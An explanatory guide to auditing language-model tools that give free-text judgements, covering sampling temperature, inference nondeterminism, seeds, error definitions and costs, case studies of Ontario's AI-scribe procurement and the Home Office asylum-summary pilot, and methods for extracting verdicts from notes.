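# Auditing language-model tools that answer in free text and vary from run to run

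## What is being audited and why the same input gives different answers

Many organisations use language models to read documents and write judgements about them. For example, an insurer may use one to assess claims, or a council may use one to sort complaints. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. It gives its judgement as free text, newly generated each time. If someone submits the same document again, the words will probably differ, and sometimes the judgement will too. Auditing such a tool means finding out how often its judgements are wrong and how far people can rely on them.

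The audit covers the whole tool: the model, the written instructions it receives (the prompt), its settings, any documents the tool looks up, and any rule that other software applies to the output. A change to any of these can change the judgement, even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a council's housing department uses a tool that reads tenants' letters about the state of their homes. For each letter, the tool writes a short note on whether the letter describes a hazard that needs an inspection. Each letter is a case, and one complete pass of the tool over a letter is a run. Somebody then assigns the decision in each note to one of a fixed set of categories, here "inspect" and "no inspection", and that category is the verdict. The auditor runs the tool five times on each of 400 letters, which makes 2,000 runs. The tool flags a hazard, meaning that the verdict is "inspect", in 600 runs,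 or 30%.

That 30% measures only how often the tool raises a flag. It would be the same if the tool flagged 120 letters on all five runs and never flagged the other 280, or if it flagged each of 200 letters on three of the five runs and never flagged the rest. It also doesn't show whether the flags are right. To check that, the auditor needs a reference answer for each letter, which is the verdict that counts as correct, usually set by experts. The error rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the reference answer, measured over the cases the tool will meet in use.

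### How a model writes a note

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic says a token in its Claude models averages about 3.5 English characters. To write a note, the model takes in the prompt and the letter and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new scores for the longer text. These steps repeat until the software draws a token that marks the end.

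Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. As the tutorial site Real Python explains, the software divides each score by the temperature, T, before it converts scores to probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose a tenant has written about black mould around a bedroom window. The note so far reads "The mould appears", and only two tokens have a real chance of coming next: "extensive", with 60%, and "minor", with 40%, at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 the split would be 55 to 45, and at 0.5 it would be 69 to 31. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%. At exactly zero, software picks the more likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

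One word can matter this much because every later token depends on it. A note that starts from extensive mould tends to go on to mention damp, breathing problems and an inspector, while one that starts from minor mould tends to go on to advice about opening windows. If 90% of the "extensive" notes and 20% of the "minor" ones end in "inspect", the tool flags this letter on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of runs. A three-to-two split over five runs would then be unremarkable. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which adds many more points where two runs can diverge.

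Setting the temperature to zero would make the runs agree, but it could raise or lower the error rate. Suppose every run then took the "extensive" path and ended in "inspect". The error rate on this letter would fall from 38% to zero if the experts think it needs an inspection, and rise from 62% to 100% if they don't. More generally, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) argues that greedy decoding, which is what temperature zero produces, hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. Over a long chain of reasoning, it can also lock in early choices that don't reflect the broader spread of answers.

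Setting the temperature to 0 can raise or lower the error rate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites an example from Miller's statistical work, a true/false test answered in a single token, with an expected score of 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0. The score changed because greedy decoding always picks the more likely answer, so the model is certain to succeed on questions it would usually get right and certain to fail on those it would usually get wrong. In practice the effect may be slight. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared temperatures on 20 questions, with five runs each. Between temperature 0 and 0.7, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 85%, while the average number of different action sequences per question rose from 1.0 to 1.7. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 82%, and its sequences rose from 2.3 to 3.3. Twenty questions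 are too few to rule out a modest change in accuracy, but the results give no sign that reducing variety also reduced errors.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Llama produced 2.3 sequences per question at temperature zero, where there should be exactly one. Anthropic tells developers in *Method*, a page of its software documentation, that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

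Part of the reason is that computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. The rounding differences usually don't change which token it chooses, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a near-tie at the point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

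The order of additions can change between two identical requests because the server may process them in batches of different sizes. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, and the size of the group affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums. A tenant's letter that reaches the server at a busy hour can therefore produce a different note from the same letter at midnight. People often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Horace He found that this explanation is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gave the same result to the last bit.

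He measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so responses can differ in wording without disagreeing on the facts.

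This noise has the most effect when the choice between tokens is close. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models on single GPUs and varied the other prompts in the batch. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The choice between "extensive" and "minor", at 60 to 40, is well inside the unstable range.

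Engineers can remove the batch effect. When He replaced the GPU routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The replacements were slower. A separate test job took 55 seconds, or 42 after some tuning, compared with 26 on the standard software. The open-source serving program SGLang has since gained a deterministic mode that builds on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But the guarantee holds only within one type of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out, and a provider with mixed hardware may send two identical requests to different types.

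Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware and batch size affect answers by running four small open models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation across set-ups was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics contest and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. The contest has only 30 problems, so 9 points is just under three problems. On a larger mathematics test, over 90% of the same model's answers diverged somewhere in their text, yet accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Stable overall accuracy can hide answers that changed from right to wrong if others changed from wrong to right. These results came from BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With the more precise 32-bit format FP32, only 2.2% of the answers diverged,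 but memory use and running time doubled.

The verdicts matter more to an auditor than the texts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers, a job much like the housing tool's. Ayyagari ran each of four judge models ten times on identical inputs through Google's cloud platform, with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the answers it compared, and the flips were concentrated in close calls. Ayyagari did not isolate the causes.

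Sometimes the auditor cannot set the temperature to zero. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, accepts requests that set the temperature for Claude 5 Sonnet, but the setting has no effect, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An auditor who checks only that the request succeeded could wrongly record that the test ran at temperature zero.

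Gateways also add variation. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, sent tens of thousands of economics questions through OpenRouter, a gateway that spreads requests for one model across several providers. One provider of DeepSeek R1 cut responses off near 4,000 tokens and another near 16,000, so the same question could get an answer on one run and only unfinished reasoning on another.

Answers can also differ because the model or the system around it has changed. Suppose the housing tool looks up past repairs at the tenant's address before it writes. If a clerk files a new repair record on Tuesday, the model receives different text on Wednesday even though the letter is the same. An auditor who saves the retrieved text with every run can at least distinguish this change from randomness in the model.

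Providers also update models without notice. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent updates and replaced GPU routines among the reasons commercial services vary at temperature zero. Akimitsu cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, which the company served under unchanged names. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Asking for a dated version helps while the provider keeps it available, but Ayyagari lost one planned comparison when the platform withdrew an older model mid-study. Five runs in one afternoon will show the randomness of the draws and some of the batch effect, but will almost certainly miss an update that arrives the next month.

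### Different words, different verdicts, wrong verdicts

Of the five notes on the mould letter, one reads "Mould in a child's bedroom; send an inspector." Another reads "Given the damp, a visit is advisable." The wording differs but the verdict is the same, though someone has to decide that "advisable" means "inspect", and that decision can introduce error. A third note reads "Advise the tenant to ventilate; no visit needed", which is a different verdict. Deciding which verdict is wrong requires the reference answer, which can't be found by comparing the notes.

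A second letter mentions a wall socket that feels warm and smells of burning. All five notes treat it as a routine repair and recommend no inspection, but the experts would send someone the same day. This is a consistent error, a wrong verdict that the tool repeats on every run. Someone who only compared runs would think the tool was perfectly reliable.

In a larger example, two rival tools each run five times on the same ten letters. The steady tool never changes its verdict on a letter, but it is wrong on two of them, so 10 of its 50 verdicts (20%) are errors. The wavering tool is right every time on six letters and four times out of five on the other four. Its verdicts differ between runs on 40% of the letters, but only 4 of its 50 verdicts (8%) are errors. An auditor without reference answers would pick the steady tool. Taking the most common of the five verdicts on each letter would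 correct all of the wavering tool's errors here, but none of the steady tool's.

Real tools can be consistent and still wrong. Akimitsu put sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems to 38 models, five times each at temperature zero. The models got 52.5% of the answers right, yet their consistency averaged between 0.86 and 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the same final answer on all five runs. Akimitsu also inserted an irrelevant passage into each problem. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage lowered accuracy from 62% to 49% but consistency only from 0.88 to 0.87, so an auditor who measured only consistency would have missed the drop in accuracy.

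Other tasks give similar results. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models picked genes from a table by a statistical threshold. They returned nearly identical lists on every run, but some of those lists had no gene in common with the correct one. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) studied the labelling of legal documents, which is closer to what the housing tool does. One model answered 24 of 30 questions about contracts consistently, and three of those answers were wrong. Another answered 25 consistently, and four were wrong. Consistency was therefore some evidence that an answer was right, but it could not show which of the consistent answers were wrong.

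### What fixing the seed changes

The random draws in a language model come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. If the seed and all other conditions are the same, the generator produces the same draws and the tool writes the same note. Cohere recommends a seed for debugging and testing in its documentation page *predictable outputs*, but cautions that updates to the model may invalidate it. Yuan and colleagues add that a change in the order of computation can also change the output, even with a fixed seed.

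Fixing the seed does not change the average error rate, even if it makes every run repeat exactly. Suppose twenty letters like the one about mould all need an inspection. With fresh draws, the tool gets each one wrong 38% of the time, so it makes 7.6 errors on average. With the seed fixed at 7, it might get the same eight letters wrong on every run. With seed 8, it would get a different set wrong. The average over seeds is still 7.6, and the tool will still have a 38% chance of getting each of next month's letters wrong. An auditor who tries a dozen seeds and keeps the one with the best score has picked the draws that happened to suit these twenty letters, and that score will not carry over to new ones.

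Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call the effect of fixing the seed "fixed randomness". The output repeats, but it is still a single sample from everything the model might have written. A fixed seed lets a second auditor reproduce a test or trace a fault, but auditors can't use it to measure how much the verdicts vary, because every run gives the same output.

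## Defining the decision, the errors and the conditions of the test

Whether to fix the seed is one of many choices that can change the result of a test. An auditor who leaves such choices open until the results are in may choose the options that make the tool look better. Writing a specification before the first run guards against this. The specification states which decision the text will inform, which cases the tool will handle, exactly how the tool is configured and what its users will see. It also lists the mistakes that count as errors and sets a limit for each.

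### The decision and the cases

In the housing department, an "inspect" verdict could mean that an inspector visits the home within a week, or only that the letter moves to the top of a pile that an officer reads in full anyway. A wrong "no inspection" verdict leaves a family living with a dangerous socket if nobody reads the letter again, but only delays help by a few days if an officer does. Suppose the council sends an inspector whenever the verdict is "inspect" and passes every other letter to the ordinary repairs queue.

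The experts who set the reference answers must then decide from the letter alone, as the tool does, whether it describes a hazard that needs an inspection within a week. If they visited the homes instead, they would find faulty boilers that tenants never mentioned, and the audit would count the tool as wrong for missing facts it never received. The council may well want to know how many hazards its tenants' letters leave out, but that is a different error rate.

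Suppose experts who read all 400 letters would find such a hazard in 100 of them. With five runs per letter, that makes 500 runs on letters with a hazard and 1,500 on letters without one. Of the tool's 600 flags, 420 fall on letters with a hazard and 180 on the others. In a real audit nobody knows these figures at the start, and most of the work goes into estimating them. But even someone who knew them all could report the tool's errors in several ways:

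- Of all 2,000 verdicts, 260 are wrong, or 13%.
- The tool misses the hazard in 80 of the 500 runs where there is one, or 16%. Its sensitivity, the share of true hazards it flags, is therefore 84%.
- It raises a false alarm in 180 of the 1,500 runs where there is no hazard, or 12%. Its specificity, the share of harmless letters it leaves unflagged, is 88%.
- Of the 600 "inspect" verdicts, 180 would send an inspector for nothing, or 30%.
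- Of the 1,400 "no inspection" verdicts, 80 would leave a hazard in place, or about 6%.

A supplier could truthfully quote the 6% and a critic the 30%, so the specification has to name the denominator.

The mix of cases also matters. If only one in ten summer letters described a hazard, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the overall error rate would fall only from 13% to 12.4%, but the share of "inspect" verdicts that lead to a wasted visit would rise from 30% to 56%. Sensitivity could also change if the summer letters were, say, handwritten or translated.

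Test cases often differ from the cases a tool will handle in use. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a facial-recognition service that the province bought to verify people's identities online. The vendor ran one test on 214 people, a sample it called too small in its own report. Another test, of whether the software could detect faked faces, covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70, so any error rate from it would not directly measure how the software performs for people aged 31 to 50.

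### The configuration and what the user sees

The specification records every part of the tool, including the dated model version and the provider. Without this record, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether a later change in the results came from a change in the tool.

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a language-model tool to summarise interviews with asylum seekers, and outsiders cannot reconstruct its configuration. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights group Open Rights Group, identifies the model as GPT-4o and says that the department has not published the prompts. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) identifies it as GPT-4, an older model. When someone requested information about how the department had evaluated its pilots, the Information Commissioner ruled that the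 department could withhold it (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

Even a fully specified tool has different error rates depending on how its output reaches the user. Take the letter about mould, which the tool flags on 62% of runs, and suppose the experts think it needs an inspection. If the council acts on a single run, it gets the wrong verdict 38% of the time. If it takes the majority of five runs, it goes wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong:

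10 × 0.38³ × 0.62² + 5 × 0.38⁴ × 0.62 + 0.38⁵ ≈ 28%

If the council sends an inspector whenever at least one of five runs flags a letter, it misses the mould hazard less than 1% of the time. But a harmless letter that the tool flags on 12% of runs would then lead to an inspection 47% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs can also increase errors. If the experts had judged that the mould letter needed no inspection, a single run would be wrong 62% of the time and the majority 72%.

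None of these rules helps with the letter about the warm socket, where all five notes recommend no inspection. An officer who checks the notes might catch the error. If officers corrected half of all missed hazards, the error rate would fall from 100% to 50% on the socket letter, and from 38% to 19% on a single run of the mould letter. But an officer who sees only a note describing the socket as a routine repair has no reason to look further, so the specification has to state whether officers read the letter as well as the note. To measure the edited version, the audit needs real officers working at their normal pace.

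### A scheme of errors for free text

A note can have the right verdict and still do damage. It may include a child with asthma who isn't in the letter, or leave out the newborn who sleeps in the mouldy room. It may also recommend an inspection because of damp when the danger is the wiring, so that the inspector brings a damp meter and never looks at the socket. A tool that ignores wiring got this verdict right only because the home was also damp, and it could get the verdict wrong on a letter where wiring is the only danger.

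These errors differ greatly in cost. Suppose a wasted visit costs the council £150, and a missed hazard costs £3,000 on average, including later repairs, compensation and harm to the tenants. Suppose also that the council receives 1,000 letters a month, in the same proportions as in the audit, and runs the tool once on each. The council would make 90 wasted visits, costing £13,500, and miss 40 hazards, costing £120,000. Missed hazards would be less than a third of the wrong verdicts but account for about nine-tenths of their cost. The overall error rate of 13% does not reflect this difference.

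To set a limit for each kind of error, the council can start from the loss it is willing to bear:

tolerable rate = acceptable monthly loss ÷ (cost of one error × number of cases in which it could occur)

With £15,000 a month for each kind, and invented costs for the errors of fact and reasoning, the limits come out as follows.

| Error | Example | Cost of one | Monthly limit | Cases in which it could occur | Tolerable rate |
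|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict: missed hazard | "No inspection" for a socket that smells of burning | £3,000 | 5 | 250 letters with a hazard | 2% |
| Wrong verdict: false alarm | "Inspect" for a dripping tap | £150 | 100 | 750 letters without a hazard | 13% |
| Invented fact | A child with asthma who is not in the letter | £300 | 50 | 1,000 notes | 5% |
| Omitted fact | No mention of the newborn in the mouldy room | £500 | 30 | 1,000 notes | 3% |
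| Right verdict, wrong reason | "Inspect" for damp when the danger is the wiring | £750 | 20 | 210 correct "inspect" notes | 10% |

By these limits, the tool's false-alarm rate of 12% is just about acceptable, but its missed-hazard rate of 16% is eight times the limit. Whether a test can tell a rate of 2% from one of 4% depends on how many letters it includes.

The costs in the table are averages for errors that matter. Some errors don't, such as leaving the colour of the front door out of a note, so the auditor also needs grades of severity. One workable rule is to grade each error by how it would affect what the next reader does. An error is minor if it changes nothing, serious if it delays the visit or sends the inspector to the wrong problem, and critical if someone could get hurt. Organisations may already grade their staff's mistakes in a similar way. *An inspection of asylum casework*,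 by ICIBI, the inspectorate that monitors the Home Office's immigration work, has an annex of error descriptors with a scoring system. Using the same scale for staff and the tool lets the auditor compare them.

The price assigned to an injury is the weakest part of this calculation, because it is mostly guesswork. The council may prefer to add a rule that any critical error leads to an investigation. It should not promise a critical-error rate of zero, because no finite test can demonstrate that.

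The scheme also needs a rule for mistakes that fit two rows. For example, the note on the socket letter might omit the burning smell and therefore recommend no inspection. The auditor can record both errors but apply a penalty only for the missed hazard.

### Ontario's test of AI medical scribes

AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and write the notes for it. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which health-care providers could buy them. As part of the selection it gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings of conversations with patients, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what was on the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved systems and counted three kinds of error:

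- Nine systems fabricated content. Some added referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and one type of invented finding was "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both. A chart in the audit shows only the six.

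Every system made at least one of these kinds of error. The housing scheme would count a wrong drug as both an omitted fact and an invented one.

All 20 vendors won approval anyway, because the scoring gave these errors little weight. Accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of 530 points (just under 4%), while a presence in Ontario counted for 159 (30%). A vendor needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for accuracy, so it could score zero on accuracy and still pass. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 accuracy points. The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias controls. Supply Ontario disagreed, calling the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria appropriate, but agreed to set minimum thresholds in future.

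The Auditor General counted systems that made errors, whereas an error rate would count notes. The audit covered 40 notes, two from each of 20 systems. If 17 systems missed mental-health details at least once and six of them did so twice, 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had this fault. The audit does not say how many systems fabricated something in both notes, so the number of notes with fabrications could be anywhere from 9 to 18 (23% to 45%).

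These percentages still describe only two conversations. If one of them contained a drug name that is easy to mishear, many systems would have got it wrong, and testing another 20 systems would not have shown how they handle other drugs. The evidence about any single system is weaker still. Even if the two recordings were a random pair from a doctor's ordinary appointments, a system that makes an error in a share p of its notes would produce two error-free notes with probability (1 − p)². That probability stays above 5% until p reaches 78%, so a clean result on both recordings could not rule out a system that makes errors in three-quarters of its notes. By the same standard, two failures out of two would rule out only error rates below 22%. The test could show that a system can make an error, which is reason enough to test it further, but not how often it does.

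The audit mentions no repeat runs, which would have helped to separate consistent errors from occasional ones. A system that named the wrong drug might do so every time or once in ten. The vendors produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times, but did not allege that any did. If a system fabricates something in half of its notes on a recording, five attempts would produce at least one note without fabrications 97% of the time, and the vendor could submit that one.

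Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had arisen only in testing, according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME. But he also said that doctors using scribes were saving five to seven hours a week, and the auditor general, Shelley Spence, had recently seen her own doctor use one. A test is supposed to predict what will happen in use, so an error shouldn't be discounted because it turned up in a test.

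A better objection is that the audited systems are out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk pointed out that the audit concerned a 2024 procurement and did not examine current use. In Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026), the emergency physician Henry Li said that models had become much more accurate since then. The figures therefore probably overstate the errors of today's scribes. We would need a new test to know by how much, which is why a specification needs to include the system's version and date.

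Defenders of the scribes also point to the doctor's role. According to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026), Crawford told reporters that doctors make the final decisions. A doctor who was at the appointment can compare the note with memory. One geriatrician told Glauser that a scribe had recorded a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as abstaining, an error the geriatrician corrected at once. Such examples show that review catches some errors, but nobody can list the ones it missed. Official guidance told Ontario's doctors to check the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario's test measured only the error rate before review, and the rate after review could be far lower.

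### The Home Office pilot of asylum summaries

The Home Office studied a summarisation tool as it was used by officials who decide asylum claims. The tool condenses transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares decision-makers who had the summaries with others who did not, in two units that the department chose because they were available. The pilot ran for eight weeks from May to June 2024, with 60 people in the test group and 15 in the comparison group, and for another eight weeks from September to October, with 45 and 15. The test group logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95.

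Technical specialists checked each summary before anyone used it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without the tool. The test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. The department concluded from this that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

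That conclusion applies only to summaries that had passed the specialists' check. It doesn't cover what happens when a decision-maker receives one of the other 9%, where harm would be most likely. Removing those summaries may also have biased the comparison. If long or confused interviews tend to produce faulty summaries, the specialists removed difficult cases from the group that used the tool, while similar cases stayed in the comparison group.

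The sample was also small. The department did not publish how many decisions the reviewers checked. Even if they had checked all 429 logged cases and upheld nine in ten in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 7 percentage points, so a tool that caused errors in one decision in 20 could have gone unnoticed.

The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small, that the two units did not represent all units, and that the methods relied on participants' self-reports. It also acknowledged that there were too few cases to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of claimants. It recommended continuous monitoring during any rollout and a full evaluation afterwards. In a survey that only 26 users answered, 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries.

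When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, the minister Alex Norris cited the pilot's figure of 9% (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). The tool went into operation a week later. Asked how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, and described quality checks and plans for feedback. He did not mention checking each summary before use. If the department does not do this, it is using a different system from the one whose decisions it compared in the pilot.

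People disagree about whether the caseworkers' own reading makes up for the missing check. A Home Office spokesperson, quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and that the department would publish updated evaluations. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the 23 minutes saved were spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This slightly overstates the problem, since a good summary can also make a full reading quicker. But caseworkers who read less of the transcript closely can catch fewer of the summary's errors.

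After the rollout, specialists in the department sampled 203 summaries. They failed 45, or 22%, and passed 139, leaving 19 in neither group. At a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' conclusion that 22% of the sample were unfit for use at the first stage and 15% at the second, both well above the pilot's 9%. The campaigners also object that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of the cases processed. That fraction matters less than how the specialists chose the sample. If they chose it at random, 203 summaries are enough to estimate the first-stage failure rate at between about 17% and 28%.

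The comparison with the pilot has a deeper problem, because the department had changed what counts as a failure. In the pilot, a summary could be removed for missing information. Under the later rule, which Illingworth quotes from a freedom of information response, a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot make a summary fail. A summary that accurately retold most of an interview but left out the claimant's account of torture could therefore pass if the reviewer still found it useful for orientation.

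## Turning free text into verdicts that can be compared

The Home Office failure rate depended partly on the rule for failing a summary, and the housing audit has a similar problem with its 2,000 notes. Before anyone can count errors, a coder (a person, a program or another model) must extract a verdict from each note. The choice of coder can greatly change the result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had a small open model answer 1,319 school mathematics problems once, then scored the same saved texts by three rules. Taking the last number in each text gave an accuracy of 90%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 88%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign, gave 55%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

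Suppose a tenant writes that the banister on the shared stairs has come loose and that her father nearly fell. Three runs of the tool produce these notes:

- Note A: "Loose banister on the shared stairs; the tenant's father nearly fell. Send an inspector this week."
- Note B: "Inspection needed within the week: the banister is loose."
- Note C: "The banister may be a hazard. An inspection could be worthwhile if the tenant cannot tighten it."

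Notes A and B have the same verdict. Note C is hedged, and a coder could reasonably put it on either side or on neither.

### Asking the tool for a final line

The easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt telling the tool to end every note with "Verdict: inspect" or "Verdict: no inspection". A program can read that line almost without error. If the council's tool already writes such a line and the council acts on it, the auditor should use it. Otherwise, adding the instruction changes the tool slightly, and the audit measures the changed version rather than the one the council uses.

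The effect of requiring a format varies by model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four structured formats, including JSON, a notation that programs can read. It tested six open models on three reasoning tasks, with and without software that blocks invalid output. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of the 144 comparisons and rose significantly in four. Three recent closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format but no software enforced it. Lee and colleagues traced most of the loss to the request itself, whereas Verma attributes it to the enforcing software.

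A required format does the most damage when it leaves the model no room to reason. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text, but only 10% when the interface forced it to put its answer straight into a program call. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six small models reasoned freely first, and their final answers were then at least about as accurate in JSON as in plain text. The verdict line should therefore come at the end of the note, so that the tool writes about the letter before it commits to a verdict.

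A format can also change answers without making them less accurate. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models questions with no wrong answer, such as to name a tree or a colour. In 144 cases a model regularly gave an unusual answer in plain text, and asking for JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of them. Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its colour in plain text and always did in JSON. A letter about a hazard leaves a tool much less freedom than "name a colour", so the effect on verdicts is probably smaller and confined to borderline letters. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), an emotional story shifted eight models' approve-or-deny decisions by less than 1 percentage point in either format.

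To check the effect of the extra line, the auditor can run the tool on the same letters with and without it and have people code both sets of notes. The auditor can also leave the tool unchanged and have a second model turn each finished note into a verdict line. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step. In an audit, though, a mistake in that second step is a coding error, not an error by the tool.

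### Extraction by rule

An auditor who cannot change the prompt can search the notes for keywords. A rule that codes every note containing "inspect" as an "inspect" verdict would code notes A and B correctly. It would also wrongly code note C as a firm recommendation and "no need to inspect" as an "inspect" verdict, and it would miss "a visit is advisable". The auditor can add patterns for these cases, but each new pattern may match text it wasn't meant to. Still, rules take very little computation and always give the same text the same code.

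Rules work best on tools that keep to a format, and models differ widely in how well they do this. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), rules failed to find an answer in 47% of a small Llama 3 model's outputs on one multiple-choice test, compared with 6% for the largest model in that family. The choice of labels can also matter. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) had models check claims against two sources. On one dataset, a Llama model gave at least one invalid answer in 14% of cases when it had to reply in codes and in 8% when it had to reply in words, while a Qwen model almost never gave an invalid answer. Comparing two tools by rule can therefore favor the one that follows formatting instructions better.

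### People with a written codebook

People can cope with wording that no rule anticipated, but they need to agree on what counts. A codebook is a set of written definitions and examples that all of them follow. For the housing notes, three entries might be enough:

- **Inspect:** the note tells or advises the council to visit the home, in whatever words. "A visit is advisable" counts.
- **No inspection:** the note proposes only a repair, advice or no action.
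- **Unclear:** the note makes a visit depend on something it leaves open, recommends two incompatible things, or stops before reaching a decision.

Note C is unclear under this codebook. Coders should see only the notes, in shuffled order. Someone who has read about the father's near fall may read note C as "inspect", and someone who knows that three notes concern the same letter may code them alike. Two people should code a first batch separately, discuss where they differed, amend the codebook and start again on fresh notes.

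One person labeling all 2,000 notes at 20 seconds each would need about 11 hours, and over that time attention slips and interpretations drift. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, gives these as reasons not to treat human labels as a gold standard. Hansen also cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of paid online workers use language models to do such tasks, so their labels may not be human judgments.

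### A second model as coder

A language model can apply the same codebook to 2,000 notes in minutes. Like the human coders, it should receive only the note. If it also received the letter about the warm socket, a capable model might detect the danger and code the tool's "routine repair" as "inspect", which would hide the tool's most serious kind of error from the audit.

A model used as a coder also writes free text, which must itself be coded. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025), models had to grade search results and give a final score in a set format, but some returned only a number and others gave partial scores with no final one. Auditors can reduce such gaps by combining methods. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a model to extract answers and fell back on rules when the model found none, which gave a usable answer for 99.9% of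 102,048 responses. Those responses answered multiple-choice questions, though, and are far easier to code than a hedged note.

### Matching texts by meaning

Fixed categories work when the auditor knows the possible verdicts in advance. For a more open question, such as what the inspector should look at, the auditor can group answers by meaning. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other, which means that anyone who accepts either one must also accept the other.

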